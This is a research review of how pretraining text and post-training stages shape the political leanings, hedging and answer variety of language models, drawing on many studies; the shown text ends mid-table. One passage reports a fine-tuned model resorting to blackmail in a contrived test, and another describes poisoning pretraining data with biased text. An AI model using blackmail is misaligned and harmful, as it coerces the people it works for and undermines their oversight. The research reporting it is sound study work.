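| Invented model | Same answer when repeated? | Same answer when options swap? | Opposite answer when the statement is reversed? |
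|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Picks the first option | Always | Never | Never |
| Always answers "support" | Always | Always | Never |
| Has settled views that cancel out | Always | Always | Always |
| Reproduces an evenly divided corpus | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |

Only the model with settled views passes all three checks. The model that always answers "support" passes the first two, the same two that Aldahoul and colleagues describe for their base models. Their results therefore rule out coin flipping and picking the first option, but a strong tendency to answer "support" could still have pulled a base model towards the centre. Reversing the survey questions would test for this tendency.

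None of the three checks distinguishes a coin flipper from a model that has learned a real division of opinion, such as the one between tenants' leaflets and landlords' letters about rent caps. A prompt that hints at who is writing can distinguish them. Given the opening of a landlord's letter, a model that has learned the division will mostly oppose the cap, while the coin flipper will still answer at random.

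Haller and colleagues make this kind of test possible because they also measured how often each model correctly predicted the individual politician's answer. Llama 3.1 70B's chat version was right 84% of the time and its base version 54.5%, which is less than the 61.6% a model would get by always giving the majority's answer. The base version wasn't guessing, though, since it was right 82% of the time on redistributing wealth and 77% on the environment, but only 22% to 27% on state security, stay-at-home parents and the punishment of criminals. On those three statements, always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would have done better. The base version's predictions depended on the politicians' earlier answers, but often in the wrong direction, perhaps because the last example influenced them so strongly.

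## What changes when a base model becomes a chatbot?

Post-training makes a model's answers sound more neutral and vary less, but it doesn't usually make the model more centrist. On forced-choice surveys, base models tend to score near the middle, and the chat models built from them score further left. The evidence that post-training reduces variety is stronger than the evidence that it causes the leftward shift.

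### The first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked language models multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared each model's opinion distribution with the public's. For a question with *N* answers in a natural order, such as from "oppose" to "support", they calculated:

similarity = 1 − *D* / (*N* − 1)

*D* is the average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is always at the other.

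Models trained with human feedback expressed opinions less similar to the public's than models without fine-tuning did, and some of them leaned left. They also gave nearly unanimous answers to some questions on which Americans are divided. For example, one model gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

The similarity score combines position and spread, and it can reward guessing. On the Massachusetts rent poll (56% for a cap, 26% against and, for this example, 18% neutral), three invented models would score as follows:

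| Invented model | *D* | Similarity to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Always supports the cap | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Always neutral | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Picks one of the three answers at random | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The random guesser scores much higher than the model that always gives the majority's answer. A base model could therefore score higher than its chat version without containing any information about public opinion. The finding is good evidence that the human-feedback models' answers had become less varied, but weaker evidence that their average opinions had moved away from the public's.

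For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, where both axes run from -10 to 10, the chat models averaged -3.7 on the economic axis and -4.2 on the social one. They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests, although the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from random answers.

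Rozado rightly calls the base model results inconclusive. About 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. He retried each failed question up to ten times, so the scores reflect only the replies that looked like answers. Another language model then assigned each reply to one of the permitted options. In the samples Rozado checked, its labels matched his for 93% of the chat models' replies but only 56% of the base models'. With so many doubtful labels, even a base model with a clear political lean could have scored near the centre.

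### The shift to the left

Faulborn and colleagues used a free-text test to compare four base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families with their chat versions. All four base models scored around 0, the centre of the scale. The chat versions scored further left in all three families, but even the most left-leaning models in the study were about halfway between the centre and the left end of the scale.

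The shift can look small or huge depending on how the researcher words the prompt. When Faulborn and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 2 7B to give its opinion on a statement, its answers were moderately left-wing. When they asked it to "please respond" to the statement, its answers were strongly right-wing, while the chat version's leaned left.

GPT-4 scored near the centre, so not all chat models lean left on this test, although a model that gave neutral answers to every question would get the same score. The study doesn't include results for GPT-4's base version, so it can't show whether post-training changed the score.

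Aldahoul and colleagues compared three newer pairs of base and chat models using survey questions for American voters from 2022 and 2024. On the 2022 questions, two of the base models scored near the centre, but the Llama 3.1 70B base model already scored -1.73, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong Democrat, who scored -3.06. All three chat models scored around -2.75. On the 2024 questions, the chat models scored between -1.84 and -2.66, and the average strong Democrat scored -2.53.

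| Model | Conservative answers from the base version, 2022 | Shift to the left after post-training, 2022 | Shift to the left after post-training, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

All three models became less centrist by this measure and ended up close to committed partisans. This is surprising if one expects post-training to make chatbots moderate.

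Aldahoul and colleagues also measured the models' consistency by the variance of their answers, which reflects only how one-sided the answers are. By this measure, the base models were about as inconsistent as the median voter or more so, while the chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The base models' shares of conservative answers imply variances of 0.77 for Llama, 0.93 for Falcon and 0.99 for Qwen, compared with an average of 0.61 for strong partisans. The fall in variance from base to chat is therefore the same shift to the left measured in another way, and it doesn't show that the chat versions' opinions fit together better.

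Faulborn and colleagues also found evidence that chat models are more consistent than base models. Except for GPT-3.5, the chat models' scores changed less when the opening of the prompt changed. Some base models also scored differently on economic and cultural questions, whereas their chat versions scored about the same on both.

### Was the lean already there?

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the lean, and that pretraining data is not its main source. The three base models were up to 2.4 points apart in 2022, but their chat versions had nearly the same score, as one would expect if different companies used similar example answers and preferences. Rozado suggests this could happen if developers trained their models on text written by ChatGPT, but he doubts that this could explain the lean of all 24 chat models he tested.

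Experiments also show that post-training can create a lean. Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default, even when they had initially leaned the other way.

But a base model could have the same lean as its chat version and still score near the centre, if enough of its answers were random. Suppose that it answers a share *r* of the questions at random and the rest as its chat version would. With each answer again counting as +1 or -1, its expected average is:

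measured lean = (1 − *r*) × chat version's lean

A chat version as one-sided as the average strong partisan would give about 19% conservative answers, which is a lean of -0.62. For random answers to mask a lean of that size in the base versions, they would have to make up 23% of Llama's answers, 58% of Falcon's and 87% of Qwen's.

This seems quite possible for Llama but not for Qwen, because the base version of Qwen gave answers that were too stable when the researchers swapped the order of the options. A habit of answering "support" could still have hidden a lean in Qwen, though.

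The sizes of the shifts give some support to the idea of a hidden lean. Llama, by far the largest of the three models, had the clearest lean as a base model and shifted the least. If larger base models answer survey questions more coherently, less of their lean would be hidden, and post-training would appear to change less. Three models are too few to establish this pattern, and they differ in many ways besides size.

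It is also unclear why the chat versions converge. Companies pretrain on much of the same web text, so their models could share a lean that becomes visible only after fine-tuning. Rozado also raises this possibility. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

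A clear lean usually appears after post-training, but these comparisons don't establish where it comes from. For Llama, at least, it is safer to say that post-training amplified the lean than that it introduced it, because the base version already leaned left in 2022.

### Neutral in tone

A model can lean left on a survey and still sound neutral in conversation. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences and let them continue freely. The base version often took a side, but not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be "a disaster for the American people". The chat version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began to list arguments on each side. It completed the Medicare sentence with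 a neutral description of the policy.

When a base model becomes a chatbot, it writes from a different point of view as well as picking more balanced arguments. Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base version continued in the voice of this conservative think tank and praised free enterprise and limited government. The chat version described the organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

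Tam included a question about cooking steak as a non-political control. The base version recommends searing the steak and finishing it in the oven, while the chat version first says that the best method is a matter of personal preference. Tam treats the two answers as similar, but the difference suggests that some of the chat version's political hedging is a general style of answering.

Tam also compared the two versions' internal activity as they processed the 84 openings. She used a classifier she had previously trained to tell Democratic from Republican tweets by the chat version's internal activity. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 for the base version and 0.07 for the chat version. The Heritage Foundation sentence alone accounts for more than a quarter of the base version's variance, but without it the standard deviation would still be nearly three times the chat version's.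 A bigger problem is that she trained the classifier on the chat version, so, as she acknowledges, it may not measure partisanship in the base version at all.

To test whether partisan activity still affects the text, Tam increased it while the models generated text. Strengthening a pattern linked to anti-Biden rhetoric made the base version call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version still described them neutrally. However, in her earlier work, a different intervention along the overall partisan direction did make the chat version change sides. The neutral tone therefore doesn't mean that post-training has removed the partisan material.

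Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left-wing lean because they used forced choices, which do not let a model hedge. But that does not explain why chat versions lean further left than base versions when both are given the same forced choice, or why Aldahoul and colleagues still found a lean, though a smaller one, when they replayed real conversations.

### Less variety in the answers

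The loss of variety is clear when researchers ask models to answer questions in the role of many different people. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave each model descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, including their age, religion and general values, and asked it to answer six questions as those people would. She then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's.

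Her models include Llama 3.1 70B's base version, three stages of Tülu 3, which was built on it, and Meta's own chat version.

| Version | Spread compared with people's | Answers matching the real respondent's |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Tülu 3 after the final reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 0.71 | 50.7% |

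The chat versions' answers had around half the spread of the base version's, but were hardly any better at predicting what each person had said. Not all of the base version's spread reflects knowledge of human disagreement, though. Its answers varied more than people's did, and always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any model in the table.

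The spread narrowed less for the five Western countries than for the other seven. It was about the same for both groups in the base version, but after SFT the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" on behalf of every respondent, although Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Most people would want a chatbot to give "never" as its own answer, but it poorly describes what the Kenyan respondents said.

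*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the variety in base models' answers is more than noise. It compared three recent base models with their chat versions on 59 economic questions from a US survey. The models wrote answers in the role of a survey participant instead of choosing from a list, which avoids any preference for particular letters or positions. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the survey's options. The researchers also asked each model to predict directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

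The table shows the average distance between the models' results and the real distributions, where lower is better. Splitting the answers evenly among the options would score 0.582.

| Model | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: chat | Predicting percentages: base | Predicting percentages: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
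| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

When answering as participants, the base models did better than both their chat versions and an even split. They also reproduced some of the real differences between groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, which random guessing would not do. The base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the chat versions roughly doubled them. So post-training reduced variety overall but exaggerated the differences between groups, as if each group had one typical member.

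On a stricter measure, which gives no credit for choosing an option close to the right one, the base models beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They put most of their answers in roughly the right part of the scale but often got the exact percentages wrong.

The chat versions were better than the base models at predicting the percentages, though the difference was negligible for Olmo 3 7B, so they still had the information that people disagree. They were worse at expressing that disagreement in their own answers, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues used a high randomness setting for them. The chat versions' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by the word pairs that recurred between answers.

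In an extreme example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a chat model answered 20 opinion questions as each of five different people, with 50 repeats of every combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. In another test, the model was supposed to answer 5 in 70% of cases and 4 in the other 30%, but it answered 5 in all 200 attempts. Santurkar and colleagues found similar near-unanimous answers in 2023, so newer models may still have the problem.

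Further training can bring variety back. Before fine-tuning on real survey responses, three of the four models in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gave answers that were too uniform. After about 3,000 examples, the typical variety of all four models' answers was close to the human level. But Ziaei got the opposite result when she trained Tülu 3 on survey answers using DPO. The share of correct predictions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the spread of answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. Training on many people's opinions evidently isn't enough to preserve their variety if the training method rewards the most likely answer for each person.

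## How much is already in the pretraining text?

Pretraining text leans left, and base models already share some of that lean, so pretraining is a plausible source of chatbots' political leanings. It explains their hedging less well, because a model that only reproduced its training text would take different sides at different times instead of avoiding them.

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2026 version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and colleagues. They estimated how much left-wing and right-wing writing went into three families of models (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia), then asked the models for their opinions on the same issues. They chose these families because the developers published the training texts and the three families' texts overlap very little.

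### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues took random samples because the pretraining corpora are too large to classify in full. They analysed about 474,000 English documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of the other datasets. They left out the code and mathematics parts.

Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document counted as partisan. If one label was left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label. The neutral label covers both centrist political writing and text unrelated to politics.

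| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
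| Olmo 3 DPO data | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining and mid-training corpora were partisan, compared with 2.5% in the post-training data, but the partisan text in the post-training data was much more one-sided. The older Olmo 2 shows the same pattern, with ratios of about 2.8 in pretraining, 3.1 in mid-training, 11.8 in SFT and 6.3 in DPO.

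The SFT ratios may partly reflect what the classifier counts as left-wing. Some of the most common topics among the partisan documents in Olmo 3's SFT data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". If the classifier gives a left-leaning label to replies that decline to stereotype people, those replies will raise the ratio even if the data contains no more left-wing answers about taxes or rents.

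To check the classifier, the researchers ran it on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 partisan documents from the Dolma corpus, which are closer to the models' training text, it found 81% and 89%. Since it misses a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text, the real skew could be larger than the table shows.

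But the classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as partisan. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be far lower, since only 6% of Dolma 3 received a partisan label. Even so, neutral documents are so common that if the classifier mistook just 1% of them for left-leaning text, these mistakes would make up about a quarter of all the documents it labelled left-leaning in Dolma 3.

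Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from popular US news outlets. Of the documents they could match to an outlet, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. This count is only partly independent of the classifier, because it includes only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. Their list of outlets also has 74 on the left and 20 on the right. The corpora may lean left in part because the most-visited American news sites do.

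### Comparing the text with the models

To compare documents with models, the researchers needed a score for each political issue. They used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictions on migration. With *S* supporting documents and *O* opposing ones, the score is:

stance of the text = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents support more environmental protection and 313 oppose it, for a score of +0.54. For restricting migration, 459 documents support it and 533 oppose it, for a score of -0.07.

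The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, which helps to offset any tendency to agree regardless of content. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to every prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is its average answer on a scale from -1 to +1, and a score near 0 means its answers are split between the two sides.

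All versions of Olmo 3 lean towards welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and against free-market economics, spending cuts and limits on migration. The base version's positions are weaker, and on two of the eight issues they are not statistically distinguishable from neutral. Pythia, which has no chat version, has no clear position on four issues and leans slightly towards restricting migration.

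This evidence for an early lean is stronger than the surveys in which base models scored near the centre, because it uses far more answers and wordings. It also fits the idea that inconsistent answers hide part of a base model's lean. But some of the base version's lean may come from the assistant-style text in Olmo 3's mid-training data.

### What the correlation shows

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of models and training texts in seven pairings and report an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Five of the pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation is 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's confidence interval runs from -0.09 to 0.93, so its stances may be unrelated to those of its training text.

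Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the scoring method makes a high correlation likely. Four of the policies are left-wing and four are right-wing. A left-leaning corpus and a left-leaning model will therefore both tend to have positive scores on the same four issues and negative scores on the other four, wherever the model's lean comes from.

Suppose a hypothetical model were equally left-wing about everything, scoring +1 on the four left-wing policies and -1 on the four right-wing ones. Based on the published document counts, its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, slightly higher than that of Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. Its correlation with the Pile would be 0.90. The reported correlations therefore confirm that the text and the models both lean left, but they are weak evidence that the models' opinions follow their training text issue by issue. Scoring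 every issue so that a positive number always means left-wing would be a harder test.

The evidence from individual issues is mixed. Law and order is among the issues on which the training text is most evenly divided, and most of the models take only a weak position on it. But documents about migration in RefinedWeb and the Pile are just as evenly divided, yet most of the models oppose restricting migration.

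The researchers also argue that the model already matches the text after pretraining, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 for Olmo 3's base version to 0.96 after SFT. But correlation doesn't measure how strong the positions are. If post-training tripled all of a model's scores, turning faint leans into strong ones, the correlation would stay the same.

The similarity of the training texts is a bigger obstacle. The stances of the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and none of the corpora leans right overall. Olmo 3's post-training data also leans left, so either stage could have produced the models' lean. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that changing the text would change the models' stances.

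In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) found a link between chat models' opinions and pretraining data that a general left-wing lean cannot easily explain. They asked eight chat models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and collected 30 answers per case from each model. They then searched five pretraining corpora for documents about the same cases and used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

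The opinions of two chat versions of the original OLMo 7B correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the opinions in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. These correlations were significantly higher than those with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. If the models and the corpus shared only a left-wing lean, the models should have resembled Democrats too.

But the link was not specific to each model's own training text. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data is private, had significant correlations with Dolma and two other corpora. Because the corpora are similar, it is again hard to identify a source. Xu and colleagues also tested no base models, and their search of OLMo's post-training data found too few relevant documents to be informative. The SFT dataset had documents on 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference dataset on only 10.

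### Why a left-leaning corpus doesn't make a moderate model

A skew in the text might explain which way a chatbot leans, but not why it so often takes neither side. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so a model that reproduced its mixture of partisan writing would take the left-wing side in 64% of its partisan answers and the right-wing side in 36%. It would resemble Birch, the invented chatbot that swings between extremes, but with a tilt to the left.

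Pretraining could explain hedging only if the corpora contained plenty of political writing that is balanced or neutral in tone. Ceron and colleagues did not measure the amount of such writing, because their neutral label also covers everything non-political. They did sort 30,000 of the neutral documents from the six datasets by topic. Most had little to do with politics, and the largest groups were casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic. About 2% were about government and elections. That is not negligible next to the 5.4% of pretraining documents that take a side, but a neutral news report about an election is very different from a reply that lays out the arguments for and against a rent cap.

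Wikipedia is an obvious source of neutral prose, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the pretraining dataset Dolma 3, or about one in 1,500, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Counting documents could understate Wikipedia's influence, since developers often train repeatedly on sources they rate highly.

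Wikipedia can also affect a corpus indirectly, through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. These include simple rules about length and repetition, a language check, and a classifier that scores each document for quality. According to Graf and colleagues, developers typically train such classifiers to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value. This could favour an encyclopedic tone in text from across the web. When Graf and colleagues ran web pages with ordinary reader comments through Dolma 3's filters, only about 7% passed, although some of the rest were not in English.

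Filtering has a less clear effect on the politics of a corpus. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 have a smaller left-wing skew than the less heavily curated RefinedWeb and Pile, which might suggest that filtering reduces the skew. But Olmo 2's mid-training corpus was more skewed than its pretraining corpus, even though mid-training text is normally of higher quality. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation changes the strength of a corpus's stance on some issues but not its direction. These comparisons also don't measure whether filters favour balanced writing over polemic, which matters more for hedging.

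### Changing the training text

Experiments that alter the training text can show cause and effect, which correlations cannot. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early one. The researchers gave two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), additional pretraining on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They then measured the models' political leanings with the Political Compass Test.

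Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in that direction. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to -3.03 on the 20-point social axis. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.6 points on that axis, and news by 0.6. Training on more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues did not turn these models into chatbots, so they did not test whether such shifts survive post-training.

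A newer experiment, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), did include post-training. The researchers continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three collections of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English and asked it about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

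With only 6,400 scripted articles added to its training, the model answered in Chinese more favourably to the government than the version without extra text almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democracy, while the version trained on random web pages called it an autocratic state.

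This experiment tests the pretraining explanation directly by changing the text while keeping the post-training the same, and the text made a difference. But the conditions made an effect easier to produce, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before the new articles, and post-training in English may have had little influence on its Chinese answers. The effect was smaller when the researchers asked the questions in languages that share few characters with Chinese.

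State media is common enough in real corpora for this to matter. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Most of the matching documents did not come from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not be enough to remove them. The overall share can be larger in less widely used languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

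Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose each language about equally often. Across 37 other countries, models also gave more favourable answers in the national language where the press was less free. The same model can therefore lean differently in different languages, which is hard to explain by a single company policy. But its post-training data may also differ between languages, and ordinary Chinese writing may be friendlier to China even without state influence.

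These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media substantially more often. This suggests that newer models also trained on such text, but not that the text affects their opinions as strongly.

Graf and colleagues got a rather different result when they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining data included small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary example answers that contained none of the biased text. The table shows how much more often these models preferred the favoured company than models trained without the biased text did.

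| Model size (parameters) | Biased share of pretraining text | Shift in the base model | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

Even one biased token in 100,000 shifted the largest base model by 11 points, but most of the effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. If the same were true of political opinions, the pretraining text would matter a great deal for base models and much less for chatbots.

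Several differences could explain why the bias lasted in Waight and colleagues' experiment but faded in this one. Waight and colleagues added their text at the end of pretraining and did the post-training in another language, while Graf and colleagues mixed theirs in throughout pretraining and used English for both stages. A preference between aircraft makers may also be easier to remove than an outlook that runs through thousands of articles. Even the largest of Graf and colleagues' models is tiny compared with those behind today's chatbots, so the trend with size may not continue.

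### Models trained on old books

Researchers have also begun to train models on historical text, which differs far more from today's web than Dolma 3 does from the Pile. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English text published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it books. The corpus has 54 billion tokens, less than 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining total.

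Luo and colleagues were concerned that ordinary post-training would bring modern language and attitudes into the model, so they built the example answers from passages in the old texts, allowing only words from the passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They tested the model's language skills and knowledge of historical events, but not its opinions.

A little evidence suggests that models trained only on historical text reproduce the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. One continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger model, given a neutral opening from a news report, wrote a birth notice. Because the first prompt had already raised the subject, the hostile text shows that the model had learned this kind of writing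 but doesn't show that it would produce it by default.

Comparing a historical model with a modern chatbot would not isolate the effect of the pretraining text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930. They point out that no available pair of models differs only in the date of the training text. Talkie is also much smaller than GPT-5.5 and had different post-training. A cleaner test would use a historical model and a modern one of the same size, and give both the same post-training on present-day example answers. If both then hedged about rent caps in the same way, the hedging would almost certainly have come from the examples.

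## Which stage of post-training moves opinions?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually moves a model's opinions more than preference tuning does, at least in the open recipes that researchers have tested stage by stage. People often attribute the shift to preference tuning because most studies compare a base model with a finished chatbot, which has been through both stages. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), for example, tested seven families of models and found that post-training moved six of them towards positions associated with the developer's country or region. That comparison can't show whether SFT or preference tuning caused the shift.

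The content of the training data seems to matter more than the stage in which it is used. Preference tuning can reverse a model's opinions if the preferred and rejected answers take opposite sides, but they rarely do in the standard datasets.

### Tracking opinions during training

Bhatia and colleagues separated the two stages by testing models repeatedly during training. They started with four base models, two versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They tested the models on 550 prompts from a collection of 8,100 by people in 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

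At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o labelled the stances. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 92% of a sample of 100 answers. For each topic and stance, they then calculated:

drift = share of the stance after a training stage − share before it

They also recorded how much of the stage had passed before the share came close to its highest or lowest point.

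For SFT, the researchers used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. They also used about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38 (38 percentage points). The shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training. The researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint only every 500 steps, so they could not have detected it much earlier. Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutral share (+0.01) but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

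The two datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models therefore moved towards the stances of the answers they imitated, although neither dataset's creators were trying to teach political opinions. Alpaca's supportive answers may partly reflect its tasks, since any model that follows an instruction to give the benefits of renewable energy will write something favourable.

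### Neutrality passed from one chatbot to another

WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Bhatia and colleagues checked 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced answers, which implies that about 45% of all the relevant examples were refusals and 27% were balanced answers. A model that copied WildChat would resemble Fir, the invented chatbot that takes no position, more than Ash, which proposes compromises.

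If developers train their models on one another's answers, their chatbots could converge without any developer choosing a political position. Rozado raised this possibility for the left-wing lean, and WildChat shows that neutrality can spread this way.

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this kind of inheritance directly in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, where the original answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the same prompts with answers from different models.

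When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model picked up two of Gemini's oddities. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When trained on the original Olmo answers, it largely did neither. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. If political hedging behaves similarly, a developer could delete every political question from the SFT data and still end up with a chatbot that hedges.

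Some developers filter their SFT data for politics. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, screened its examples for ideological sensitivity as well as safety and licensing. The Gemini experiment suggests such a filter may change a model's opinions less than the developers expect.

Inheritance also makes it harder to tell which stage is ultimately responsible. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with both SFT and RLHF, and the model's neutrality may have come from the RLHF. If so, SFT on WildChat would be passing on the effects of GPT-3.5's preference tuning.

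### Preference tuning with standard data

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. They compared DPO with both PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

The researchers report "minimal to no value drift" from preference tuning. They attribute this to the training data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers about a rent cap are neutral, training the model to prefer the clearer one should not change its position.

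However, their results for UltraFeedback show more movement than this suggests. The table gives the change in the neutral share.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
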